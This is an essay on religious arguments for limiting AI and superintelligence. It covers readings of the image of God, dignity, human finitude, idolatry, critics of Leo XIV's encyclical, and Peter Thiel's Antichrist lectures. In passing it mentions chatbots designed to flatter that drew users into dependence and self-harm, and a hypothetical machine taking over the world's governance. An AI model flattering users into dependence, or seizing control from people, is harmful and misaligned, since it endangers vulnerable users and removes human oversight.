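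A rule can work even when the boundary it relies on is vague. People become adults gradually, but laws that pick an age work tolerably well because a legislature chose the number and courts apply it. For AI, a legislature could choose something measurable in advance, such as the amount of computing power in a training run, although this becomes a worse guide as engineers learn to get more from the same machines. It could also choose an event, as the Nobel laureates' assembly did with fully automated self-improvement. On most accounts of how superintelligence might arise, such an event would come first, and a laboratory's managers would know they were about to cause it. Either limit would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Without such a limit and someone outside the company to apply it, each laboratory decides for itself whether it has gone far enough to stop, with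 no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

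## Human dignity and the image of God

Religious leaders most often justify limits on AI by appealing to human dignity. They take the idea from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes humankind, male and female, in his own image and gives them dominion over the other creatures. In the ninth chapter, murder is wrong because humans are made in God's image. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, compares God with a man who stamps coins. The man's coins are all alike, but God stamped everyone with the die of Adam and no two people are the same. Judges recited the comparison to witnesses in capital trials so that they understood that a person killed by careless testimony could not be replaced.

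Genesis says that God made humans in his image but doesn't explain what the likeness is. Theologians have given three main answers: a capacity such as reason, the task of running the world, and a relationship with God. The choice matters for AI because a machine might rival people at reasoning or governing without sharing their relationship with God.

### Reason, rule and relationship

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* begins with the capacity reading, which holds that people resemble God because they can reason and choose. It calls intelligence "an essential aspect" of how God created humans in his image, and follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing intellect, which grasps a truth at once, from reason, which works towards it in steps. It then widens "rational" to cover willing, loving, choosing and desiring, along with the bodily functions connected with them. AI researchers often call a machine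 intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. The wider meaning is meant to be one that a machine could not satisfy just by answering well.

The task reading starts from God's instructions to the first humans to rule the other creatures and to till and keep the garden. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Walter Kim, who signed the Joint Statement, explains that rulers in the ancient Near East used the idea of a god's image to legitimise their power, and that Genesis extended this royal dignity to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike.

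The 2019 evangelical Statement of Principles bases its main prohibition on the reading of the image of God as a task. The text is reprinted in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches from the Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC). Article 1 denies that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone, and Article 7 treats ordinary work as a share in that stewardship. But Article 1 also mentions two capacities, moral agency and creativity. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) summarises the article by calling man a creature in the image of "the Supreme Intelligence", as if the article were mainly about the mind.

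On the relational reading, people are like God because he made them for communion with himself and with one another. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth found this in the words "male and female", since Genesis speaks of two people rather than a solitary thinker. Christians can add that God himself is relational, as a Trinity of three persons. Leo XIV takes this approach in the second chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, presenting the human person as the image of the Triune God. According to Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he concludes from this that human dignity comes before any judgment of what someone can do or produce. The Vatican's own summary adds that the person, as this image, has inviolable rights.

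*Antiqua et nova* also presents the relational reading and then the task reading, without ranking them. It seems to treat the three readings as aspects of a single teaching, which is reasonable in a document meant for parents and pastors, but it leaves open which aspect supports human worth if they do not all apply.

The signers of the Joint Statement could not appeal to the Trinity, because many of them were Jews. They say near the start, in a sentence that Christian Daily quotes, that people formed in the Creator's image have inherent dignity, fundamental rights, a "capacity to co-create with the Divine" and a responsibility to "steward our humanity and our world". The statement therefore includes both a capacity and a task, but it only hints at relationship, through the idea that people owe this responsibility to God as well as to themselves.

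Southern Baptists have gone on to base human worth on something more fundamental than any of these. In an article introducing the 2019 Statement, the ERLC allowed that people have unusual powers of reason and "even relational capacity", but tied their worth to the "status and role" that God gave them. Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans in June 2023 went further and criticised, in a resolution reprinted in the guide, ideas of humanity "rooted merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". Ontological status is what someone is, as opposed to what they can do. On this view, people have worth because God grants it, and reason, work and friendship are things that creatures with this worth typically have.

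### From equal worth to a limit on building

None of the declarations sets out the argument from dignity in full, but their authors supply the parts:

1. Every person has equal worth, which nobody has to earn.
2. No project may treat persons as mere means or as replaceable.
3. Some AI projects do so by design.
4. Therefore nobody may build those projects as designed.

All the texts share the first premise. The second is close to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. The word "merely" matters, because people use one another as means all the time. Someone who hires a plumber uses him to mend a pipe, but wrongs him only if they ignore that he has purposes of his own, for instance by locking him in until he finishes.

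To see what the third premise requires, suppose a hospital's managers commission a model to allocate intensive-care beds by each patient's expected future earnings. The model would be wrong even if nobody misused it, because it ranks people by their economic value whenever it works properly. Article 4 of the 2019 Statement says that utilitarian approaches to distributing healthcare should not override the dignity of human life. This model would do that, so the hospital should not build it. But if the engineers replaced earnings with medical need, the argument would no longer count against the model. The argument rules out particular designs, and it rules out a whole kind of technology only if every design of that kind has the same fault.

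It is harder to say what counts as treating a person as replaceable. A warehouse owner who replaces workers with robots may dismiss them unjustly without thinking that the robots have taken their place as persons. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This amounts to a plan to make people replaceable in the labour market, but it offends against dignity only if someone adds that people are worth what their work is worth.

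The Vatican warns that too close a comparison between human intelligence and AI may lead people to value one another for the work they can perform. The ERLC criticizes a materialist outlook that reduces a person's value to "economic utility". Both criticisms seem fair, but they are directed at an idea that may accompany the technology. A company could build the same machine while rejecting that idea and planning to share the proceeds with everyone the machine put out of work. The evangelical signers would still object if people then settled into "lives of pure leisure", as they say in Article 7, but that objection is about how people should live, since being idle doesn't reduce anyone's worth.

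So the argument is convincing against systems with a degrading purpose but incomplete against superintelligence. For the third premise to cover superintelligence, surpassing people at most cognitive tasks would itself have to be a way of treating them as mere means or as replaceable, and the declarations do not show that it is.

### What the theology adds to human rights

A person with no religion can accept all four steps. The Joint Statement itself moves directly from the image of God to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 and which does not mention God. Brazil's delegates had proposed that its first article refer to the image and likeness of God, but they withdrew the proposal. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who worked on the project's philosophical background, reported that the participants agreed about the rights on condition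 that nobody asked them why. The Vatican takes a similar view, quoting a description of human rights as "an important point of convergence".

But the religious premise supports several claims that a secular account could not easily support. One is that people have equal worth despite their unequal abilities. John Rawls, the most influential secular theorist of justice in the last century, based equality on the capacity for a sense of justice and for a plan of life, and argued that anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree counts fully. This works well for nearly everyone, but Rawls admitted that people who permanently lack the capacity might present a difficulty. Someone who believes that God confers worth directly does not face this difficulty. Secular thinkers can also simply assert that all humans are equal, as the Universal Declaration in effect does, but this does not explain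 why they are equal.

The evangelical signers also exclude machines permanently. In Article 12, they accept that AI "will far surpass many human abilities" but deny that it will ever have the same worth as image bearers. If worth depended on reasoning or the ability to suffer, they could not rule this out without knowing what engineers will build. They can rule it out because, in their view, worth depends on what God has conferred and on whom. People who do not share this belief have no reason to accept the exclusion on the signers' word, and some think that a sufficiently advanced machine could have moral claims of its own.

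The third place concerns government. In Article 11 the evangelical signers say that nobody should delegate governing authority even to highly advanced AI, because God granted that authority to human beings alone. They therefore could not accept even an AI that governed well. A secular defender of rights might accept one if people could remove it and it kept their liberties safe.

### A superintelligent machine and a woman who cannot speak

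A thirty-year-old woman lives in a care home. She has never spoken, does not understand numbers and cannot wash or feed herself, but she turns her head when her brother comes in. A company in the same city runs a machine that outperforms every human at most cognitive tasks. It is better than her doctors at planning her medication and better than most theologians at Hebrew.

Both the woman and the machine are a problem for the capacity reading. If people have worth because they can reason, the machine seems to have more of what matters than the woman or her doctors do. Humans would then have ranked first only until something else reasoned better.

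Defenders of this reading can reply that the woman shares in a rational nature even though she will never exercise it. The Vatican says that the capacity belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", and that dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an older person who is suffering. Aquinas also held that the image remains in people who lack the use of reason, but he borrowed Augustine's description of the image in them as so worn away that it almost amounts to nothing. The reply protects the woman because she belongs to humankind. Reason explains why humankind matters, but her own abilities play no part.

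They can also deny that the machine reasons. *Antiqua et nova* says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that its abilities amount to "only a fraction" of those of the human mind. This rules out the machine as a rival but does not help the woman. The denial may also be less secure than it looks, since the document says AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which allows that a later system might. And if the denial is right, it weakens the case for a limit, because a machine that lacks whatever gives people their worth does not rival them in worth, however well it performs.

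On the task reading, the woman seems to be excluded because she cannot rule or tend anything. Kim's historical point helps here, because a child who inherits a throne is king before he can read, and regents govern for him. If Genesis gives every human being a royal office, she holds it too, and her family and nurses exercise it on her behalf. The machine does not lower her rank, but there is a danger that it could manage farms, forests and cities so much better than people do that everybody, disabled or not, would keep the office but have nothing to govern.

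The task reading supports a more direct objection to some uses of superintelligence than the other readings do. Handing the world over to a machine would mean abandoning work that God gave to people, even if the machine did it well. But this objection applies only to the handover, and a company might build the system and keep people in charge of it. Extending the objection to building the system would require evidence that people could not keep control or would gradually give it up.

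The relational reading looks best for the woman, because God has called her and her brother loves her, and the machine's score on any test is irrelevant to both. But even under the heading "Relationality", *Antiqua et nova* describes people as "possessing the capacity to know one another". If the woman has to do the knowing and loving herself, her dignity again depends on her capacities, so the relational reading protects her only if God's side of the relationship is enough. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, makes a comparable argument without God. She writes that everyone is "some mother's child", and that this gives a person a claim on others whatever that person can do.

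If the woman's standing is this secure, the machine's existence does not threaten it. The relational reading then gives a reason against building the machine only when combined with a premise about what the machine would do.

One candidate is that it would damage relationships. The texts support this well, but for a different sort of product. The ERLC's guide describes a teenager who withdraws from other people into conversations with a chatbot, some of them about self-harm, and tells churches that AI should never replace human community. The Vatican fears that people who turn to machines for companionship will exchange real relationships for "a lifeless image". A chatbot does not have to be very clever to do this, and a superintelligence that only proved theorems in a sealed laboratory would probably damage fewer relationships than a mediocre companion app.

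Another possible premise is that people would begin to judge the woman by the machine's standard. Once a machine does almost all valuable work, a government looking for savings might ask what it gets in return for her care. This fear is reasonable, since governments already ask such questions. But it is a prediction about politics, and a law guaranteeing her care would address it more directly than a ban on the machine. The remaining premise is that the machine might kill or subjugate people, including her. That would justify stopping it, and an atheist could make the same argument.

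### Whether dignity applies to building

The difficulty with superintelligence suggests a more general objection. Dignity governs how people treat one another, and an unused machine does not affect how anyone is treated. On this view, believers should restrict what companies do with AI but not whether they build it.

Some of the Catholic language supports the objection that religious declarations limit the use of AI but not its development. The Vatican says that the Church opposes "applications" that threaten life or dignity. It also quotes Pope Francis, who wanted dignity and fraternity to serve as criteria for evaluating technologies "before they are employed". Such an evaluation would come earlier than a limit on use normally applies, but a company could still build a system before submitting it for evaluation and comply fully.

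There are two good replies. The first is that building an AI system already involves people, including those who label the training data and those whose writing or photographs go into it, and a developer can exploit them before anyone uses the product. Article 8 of the evangelical Statement adds that informed consent is necessary but is not the only ethical standard for using personal data, so a signed form would not settle whether the developer had treated these people properly. The second reply is that engineers usually build for a purpose. The managers who ordered the intensive-care model had already decided to rank patients by income, and people can object to that before the model is used on any patient. *Antiqua et nova* provides for such objections by saying that evaluation must cover the means and the vision of the person built into a system as well as its ends.

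These replies work less well for a general-purpose system, whose makers may have no degrading use in mind. A defender of the ban could still reasonably argue from dignity that a company that endangers everybody for its own profit uses them as mere means, whatever it intends to do with the system. But airlines and chemical plants also expose people to danger for profit, and most people accept them because the danger is small and someone has checked. Dignity is a reason why the company must justify the risk to the people who bear it, but the argument does not support a prohibition without some estimate of how large the risk is, which dignity cannot provide.

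### Whether a machine can endanger a worth that God secures

The other objection, from inside the faith, is that if God gives people their worth, no machine can take it away, so believers have nothing to fear from superintelligence. The evangelical texts come close to saying this. The preamble to the 2019 Statement tells Christians not to fear any technological development, because "nothing will ever supplant the image of God" in human beings. The ERLC likewise wrote that nothing can change who people are as image bearers, however advanced AI becomes.

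The objection succeeds against one argument for a ban, because someone who says that superintelligence would make human beings worthless cannot also hold that their worth depends on God alone. Some of the signers use loose language about this. When Ryan Anderson signed the Joint Statement, he spoke of the risk of AI "distorting the dignity of the human person", according to EPPC, and Kim wrote that the point of all technology is "the elevation of human worth". If worth is equal and comes from God, technology can neither distort it nor raise it. Presumably they meant that technology can change how far people respect it. Pope Francis was more exact in a sentence quoted in *Antiqua et nova*, where he asked that technologies respect dignity and "increase its expression".

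A person's worth is separate from whether others respect it, so the fact that it cannot be lost is no reason to be careless about respecting it. Enslaved people never lost any of their worth, and that is why enslaving them was wrong. Genesis likewise forbids murder because the victim bears God's image, which no murderer can remove. The encyclical also allows for this distinction, since Leo XIV, according to Catholic Climate Covenant, describes several dimensions of dignity and stresses the one that does not depend on circumstances or abilities. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), from the Vatican's doctrinal office, had already separated this permanent dignity from social dignity, which people can lack when they live in conditions unworthy of them. A machine could do great harm to people's social dignity.

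The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in the evangelical Statement. In Article 1 the signers say that nobody should use technology to usurp human dominion, which implies that somebody could. In Article 12 they say that nothing people create will supplant humanity as God's image bearers. Both can be true, because a usurper can take a throne without becoming the rightful king. In the same way, a machine could take over the government of the world while human beings kept the office God gave them, and the takeover would wrong them because the office was still theirs.

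The signers are confident that nothing people create can "thwart" God's plan of redemption, but they do not take this to mean that no catastrophe can happen. That reading would count against controls on weapons as much as against limits on AI. Article 10 requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI substantially enables, which would be pointless if providence made precautions unnecessary.

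## Human creativity, human limits and idolatry

Most of the religious leaders who ask for limits on AI also admire invention. They believe that God gave people the power to make new things, which gives them a reason to build AI. They also believe that God made people as creatures, with bodies, short lives and partial knowledge. Some of these leaders argue that people must therefore limit what they build, even if the machine is safe.

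### Why believers have reason to build

In paragraphs 9 and 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV treats discoveries as talents entrusted to humanity and invention as a share in God's creative act. "Talents" recalls a parable in Matthew's gospel, in which a master going abroad leaves large sums of money with three servants. Two trade with it and double it. The third is afraid and buries his share, and the master condemns him for it. On this reading, a researcher who could find a treatment for malaria but gives up out of fear has failed in a duty. But the money still belongs to the master, so the servants also have to account for how they used it.

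The Joint Statement refers to a "capacity to co-create with the Divine". The rabbis of the Talmud similarly taught that a judge who gives a true verdict becomes God's partner in creation. In a later rabbinic story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer, and Akiva shows him ears of wheat beside loaves of bread. In a story from the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. When the man cannot answer Zeira's questions, Zeira tells him to return to dust. Nobody in the story criticises Rava for making him.

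God and people are not equal partners in co-creation. In the Bible, only God is the subject of the Hebrew verb that Genesis uses for creating the world, while people work with what already exists. J. R. R. Tolkien, whom Leo quotes in the encyclical, called storytellers "sub-creators" for this reason. An engineer who trains a model on other people's sentences, using silicon and electricity, also works with what already exists, so AI seems to count as co-creation just as bread does.

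The leaders apply this hope to illness above all. Moore and Rodriguez had illness in mind when they asked for tools to be built quickly, and Torjesen of BioLogos wrote that AI could help people overcome "the major environmental and health problems we face", according to Christian Daily. Another signer, Ryan Anderson, saw potential for "profound contributions to human flourishing", as quoted in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025). Believers who think people have a duty to develop their talents cannot defend a limit by appealing to a general suspicion of technology, so they have to explain how the machine they want to forbid differs from other technology.

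### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Leo opens the encyclical, in paragraphs 7 to 10, with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower meant to reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech, and they abandon the work. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court gets permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Priests, goldsmiths, perfumers and one man's daughters each repair a stretch of wall, many of them opposite their own houses.

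For Leo, Babel represents an effort that "arises from self-affirmation" and "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency", in words quoted by Del Brocco (2026), in *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*. An early medieval Jewish retelling fits this reading well. When a worker fell from the tower nobody took any notice, but when a brick fell the builders sat down and wept. Jerusalem's walls, by contrast, rose "through the shared responsibility of all", a phrase that Ned Desmond quotes in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*

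Del Brocco connects the contrast between Babel and Nehemiah with synodality, the practice of making decisions by meeting, listening and discerning together, which Pope Francis promoted in the Church. A hospital director who installed an AI triage system without asking the nurses would be building like the people of Babel, even if the system worked well. The director would be closer to Nehemiah if nurses and patients helped design the system and kept the power to correct it.

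Chopra-McGowan, who teaches the Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, objects that the biblical traditions do not fit such a neat opposition. Nehemiah's conduct supports her. He arms his workers against hostile neighbours, and late in the book he beats men who married foreign women and pulls out their hair. First Things' *Nehemiah’s secret* defends even this as zeal, comparing it to Jesus overturning the tables in the Temple. Leo can avoid the problem because he draws only on chapters 2 to 6, and readers can learn from how Nehemiah built a wall without approving of everything he did.

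The agreement among the builders of Babel is harder to deal with. Genesis mentions no tyrant and no dissenters, and the people say to one another, "Come, let us build", whereas Nehemiah faced many opponents. Shared responsibility therefore cannot be the whole difference between the two projects. They also differed in purpose, since the people at Babel meant to reach heaven and win fame by their own power. Leo returns to this kind of ambition later in the encyclical, when he discusses transhumanism.

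### Transhumanism and the good of limits

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and, if possible, death. Many of them expect superintelligence to do most of the necessary science. Leo criticises the movement in paragraphs 115 to 117 and presents human limits as a good in paragraphs 118 to 122. First Things' *A Boomer, But An Augustinian* summarises his view as being that limitations "are to be cherished and protected, not wished away". The National Association of Evangelicals similarly describes human beings as having "divine purposes and parameters by which we will flourish".

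The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. God made human beings finite, and this was not a mistake.
2. Some of the best things in human life depend on finitude.
3. A project to free people from finitude would destroy those things and reject the place God gave them.
4. So nobody should pursue such a project.

Leo supports the second step when he contrasts machine learning with the way people learn. In a passage Desmond quotes, he writes that people grow "through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity". Someone who could never be wrong would never need forgiveness. A woman's promise to stay with her husband is valuable to him partly because she has only one life and could have spent it differently. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who was not religious, argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually bore anyone who kept a recognisably human character.

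Nick Bostrom wrote a fable against this way of thinking in 2005. In it, a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and over the centuries the kingdom's wise men come to say that being eaten is natural and gives life meaning. When engineers finally kill the dragon, everyone regrets not having started sooner. Bostrom is criticizing the habit of praising whatever people cannot change, and some limits do deserve no praise. Dementia destroys a person's ability to keep promises and ask forgiveness, so someone who values human limits because they make promises and forgiveness possible has good reason to want it cured.

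Christians also have difficulty defending human limits, because St Paul called death "the last enemy" and they hope for eternal life. Dante coined a verb, *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human when God raises him to heaven. Christians can consistently reject attempts to obtain by technical means what they believe only God can give. But an atheist has no reason to adopt this position, and it applies only to projects that aim to escape the human condition, so it does not cover a company that builds a superintelligence to design better batteries.

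In paragraph 126 Leo seems to go further, writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He evidently means that humanity itself must not be superseded, whatever machines can do better, since he also writes that AI systems "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity" and counts this as a benefit. If "surpassed" meant "outperformed", his claim would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

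Some people do want AI to supersede humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that AI would succeed human beings and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Anyone who built a superintelligence as humanity's successor would clearly violate paragraph 126. A company that built the same machine as a tool would less clearly violate it, unless the tool would in practice become the successor. Whether it would depends on whether people could control it, which cannot be determined from the encyclical's account of human nature.

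### What would count as idolatry

The Joint Statement goes beyond asking for safety and says that "we must refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". Idolatry means giving something other than God the worship, trust or obedience that belongs to God alone. The Catholic catechism counts the worship of power, money and the state as idolatry, and a person can treat any of these as a god without kneeling to it, even while attending church every Sunday.

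The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), warns against turning to AI for meaning that only God can give, and against "substituting God for an artifact". It compares AI with the idols of the psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. AI may be more tempting than these idols because it at least seems to speak.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future that openly met the definition. Its official purpose was to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Few AI projects state such an aim so openly, and ordinary reliance on a machine is not idolatry. A doctor may trust a program to read X-rays because it has been right 98 times in 100, but she trusts it only for that task and will trust it less if it starts making mistakes.

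It would be different if a government bound itself to obey a system on every question, allowed no appeal and ruled out ever reconsidering. Investors in a superintelligence might also come to accept any harm to other people to bring it about, because they expected it to abolish death. Backers of an ordinary project can name something that would make them give it up, such as a death rate or a sum of money. If a project's backers cannot, a believer has good reason to suspect that they have made it a god.

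This test applies to how people treat a machine, and a story in the Bible suggests it may be of little help in deciding whether to build one. When snakes were killing the Israelites in the desert, God told Moses to make a bronze serpent, and anyone who had been bitten and looked at it lived. Centuries later people were burning incense to it, so King Hezekiah smashed it, though Moses had done nothing wrong in making it. People might likewise come to worship an AI system that cured diseases. The story would then justify taking the system away from them, but not a ban on making it.

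A limit on design is easier to justify. Desmond quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, on developers who deliberately give their systems emotional language and long memories so that people attribute an inner life to them. Suleyman wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products. Someone worried about idolatry has the same reason he does to forbid this kind of design in advance, because its makers intend people to become attached. These makers resemble Aaron more than Moses, since Aaron made the golden calf for people who had asked him for gods.

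### A safe machine that nearly everyone wants

Imagine that in 2070 a consortium asks for permission to build a superintelligence. Mathematicians have proved that it will do what its operators ask and stop when they tell it to, and rival teams have spent ten years checking the proof. In a vote held in every country, 96 percent of adults approve. Sister Agnes, a Carmelite, votes against. She accepts the proof and the vote count, so any remaining argument she has against building it must rest on what human beings are.

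Sister Agnes cannot object merely that the machine would be more intelligent than people. Catholic tradition holds that angels are already more intelligent than people, and Thomas Aquinas placed the human intellect lowest among those that God made. In the book of Revelation, John falls at an angel's feet and the angel tells him to worship God instead. So a creature can be far superior to people without being owed their worship or insulting their dignity. She might reply that God made the angels, whereas people would be making this machine. But people already make things that exceed their own abilities, from cranes to chess programs, and Leo does not object to that.

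The story of Babel gives Sister Agnes more help. Its builders were wrong because of what they wanted, even though they agreed with one another and nothing in Genesis suggests that the tower was about to collapse. She therefore needs to read the consortium's plans. If the machine will design drugs and prove theorems, she will find little to oppose. If the plan is to breed people who never age and never need one another, Leo's paragraphs on finitude apply in full. If everyone intends to stop deliberating and do whatever the machine advises, she can call it idolatry, made worse by the 96 percent approval.

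She might also predict that people will come to worship the machine whatever the consortium intends. The fear is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about how people behave. The consortium could run a trial with weaker systems in one region, and if people did not worship them, her objection would be much weaker.

The argument from creaturely limits therefore rules out certain reasons for building a superintelligence, but not superintelligence itself. To justify a complete ban, Sister Agnes would have to show that anyone who builds one must be motivated by a wish to escape creaturehood or replace God, which would be hard to show of a consortium interested mainly in malaria.

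She distinguishes two kinds of grounds for a limit. Conditional grounds are facts that engineers or voters could change, such as the lack of a way to control the machine. Unconditional grounds hold whatever engineers or voters discover or decide. Several of the declarations combine both.

| Text | Conditional grounds | Unconditional grounds | Would it forbid the 2070 machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement, 2019 | None for a ban on building | Nobody may usurp human dominion | No, if people continue to govern |
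| *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | None for a ban on building | No artifact may take God's place | No, but it would forbid worshipping it |
| Letter to President Trump, May 2025 | Nobody knows how to control such machines | None attached to the limit | No |
| *Fraternity in the Age of AI*, September 2025 | No scientific consensus or public consent | Human intelligence "must never be devalued" | No, if people still value human thought |
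| Joint Statement, October 2025 | Not yet agreed to be safe, controllable and wanted | No worship of AI; AI must remain a tool | No, if an obedient machine counts as a tool |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No scientific consensus or public buy-in | None | No |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Moral guardrails need time to develop | Finitude is good; humanity must never be replaced or surpassed | Only if its makers meant it to supersede humanity |
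| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | No means to monitor and halt self-improvement | None attached to that rule | No |

The texts that forbid building superintelligence do so on conditional grounds. Leo XIV makes the strongest unconditional claims, but his encyclical does not forbid building it. The Joint Statement uses both kinds of grounds, applying safety and consent to whether anyone may build superintelligence and the refusal of idolatry to how people may treat it once it is built.

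This arrangement lets Jews, evangelicals, Catholics and atheists support the same prohibition without agreeing about human limits. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* gives an unconditional Catholic case for a future in which people, not algorithms, decide where humanity goes, on the grounds that human intelligence is "distinct and sacred". Even this case would allow the consortium's machine, as long as people really did continue to decide.

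### Medicine and "playing God"

A sceptic could say that all such arguments amount to a complaint about playing God, which would apply equally to medicine. Preachers have wrongly opposed medicine on these grounds before. In 1722 the Reverend Edmund Massey told a London congregation that inoculation against smallpox was sinful because God sends diseases to test or punish people. If people had rejected inoculation out of respect for human limits, smallpox would have gone on killing them.

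Religious opinion was divided. In Boston a year earlier, the Puritan minister Cotton Mather had campaigned for inoculation despite fierce opposition from one of the town's leading physicians. The book of Sirach, which is included in Catholic Bibles, tells readers to honour the physician because God created him. Believers can say that healing restores people to the life God gave them, and that transhumanists want to exchange that life for another kind.

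This distinction works for insulin and for uploading minds to computers, but it is unreliable for cases between them. A vaccine gives people immunity they did not have naturally. A drug that kept people of seventy as healthy as they had been at forty would prevent much cancer and heart disease, and it would also change what a human life is like. A defender of limits can ask whether its users still accept that they will die and still need other people, but no regulator can test for that. The sceptic is right that "playing God" is too vague to support a law. Some people use the phrase for someone who gambles with everybody's lives on his own judgment. That is a serious charge, but it concerns danger and consent and would not apply to the 2070 machine.

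### Two Catholic critics of the encyclical

Desmond, a conservative Catholic who works in Silicon Valley, thinks Leo was so attached to the image of Nehemiah that it became a "blind spot". In his view, it led the Pope to trust in encounter and mutual listening while AI companies moved "at light speed". He points to the press conference for the encyclical, where Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared beside the Pope. Desmond thinks the companies gained the approval of a great moral authority and gave up very little in return. He also criticises Leo for writing that imitated empathy can be "at times genuinely helpful", since chatbots designed to flatter have drawn some users into dependence and self-harm.

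The complaint about speed is a good one. If discernment takes years and a new model takes months, the companies will have made their decisions before the conversation ends. But this is a stronger argument against dialogue without a limit on AI development than against dialogue itself. A pause like the one the Joint Statement's signers demanded would give people time to talk.

Nehemiah is also a better model for Desmond's purposes than Desmond allows. The wall took 52 days. Nehemiah's opponents invited him four times to meet them in the plain of Ono, and he refused each time because he had work to do and suspected that they meant to harm him. Both details come from chapter 6, one of the chapters Leo uses, according to the Order of the Holy Sepulchre. The image can support shared work among the people affected and a refusal to negotiate with those who want the work to fail.

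Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, wanted an encyclical more hostile to AI. In a New York Times column summarised in The Week's *AI*, he argued that Leo had missed the moral of Babel, which is "Don't build it!" and not that the builders should have consulted more stakeholders. In excerpts quoted in a blog post, *Eh?* (2026), he regards the rise of AI as "unambiguously evil", so advice about using it ethically does not interest him. He suspects that Leo was rebuking people like him by praising the "authentic realism" of working out what can be achieved.

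Walther is right that God does not propose a better tower in Genesis. But Leo put Nehemiah beside Babel to say that some building is good, and in a later message, reported by the Order of the Holy Sepulchre, he wrote that "we must also build" and should not fear AI. Walther needs to show that AI as a whole resembles the tower. That is hard to believe of a program that finds tuberculosis on X-rays in a district with no radiologist. He could answer that medicine stops being a humane profession when it adopts such programs, a danger he complains Leo ignored, but a patient who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed might disagree.

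His more persuasive criticism appears in The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, where he asks what Leo's praise of humanity means if it does not stop people from having computers read, write and think for them. His wife pointed out that the Pope could have restricted AI in Catholic schools, or required pupils to write exams by hand. Either rule would have put the teaching on finitude into practice where the Pope has real authority. Church authorities could still issue such rules separately, but their omission makes the teaching look less demanding.

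Other critics also thought Leo was too mild. Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* accuses him of "acquiescence to technological development", although Leo insists that the future of AI is not pre-determined. The Lutheran Witness' *The Pope Underestimates AI* argues that he treats AI like any other industrial product, even though it now threatens lawyers, doctors and teachers. The Week also reports the opposite complaint from Barton Swaim of the Wall Street Journal, who called demands for governments to regulate AI incoherent and dangerous because nobody yet understands its moral significance.

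### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a Protestant investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, believes that people who want limits on AI may be more dangerous than the technology. He lectured in San Francisco in 2025 and near the Vatican in March 2026 on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom Christians expect at the end of history. The Catholic universities first associated with the Rome lectures later denied official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the essay "The Pope and the Antichrist" in First Things.

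Peter Thiel's argument starts from fear. In a 2024 interview quoted by Seen & Unseen, he said that the Antichrist would come to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time", with the slogan "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account, explains that people terrified of nuclear power, fossil fuels and AI will trust anyone who promises to protect them. Only a world government could stop a technology everywhere, and if it became a tyranny, nobody could escape it. In the San Francisco lectures, according to Arc Magazine, Thiel said the question "one world or not" was in a sense the same as "antichrist or Armageddon".

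Thiel sometimes uses "the Antichrist" to mean a type of person rather than one individual. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, he described this type as aspiring to dominate the world and gave Nero and perhaps Napoleon as examples. In remarks reported by RealClearReligion's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Obsession* (2025), he said the modern version would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who campaigns against building superhuman machines. According to *EA as Antichrist*, he thinks stopping AI would be especially harmful because AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

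Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. He adds that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith if its supporters are cast as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". Both points are fair, but Thiel's argument could be correct even if he profits from it. Without the theology, he is claiming that an authority strong enough to inspect every data centre in the world could abuse its power, and people who aren't religious have worried about the same thing.

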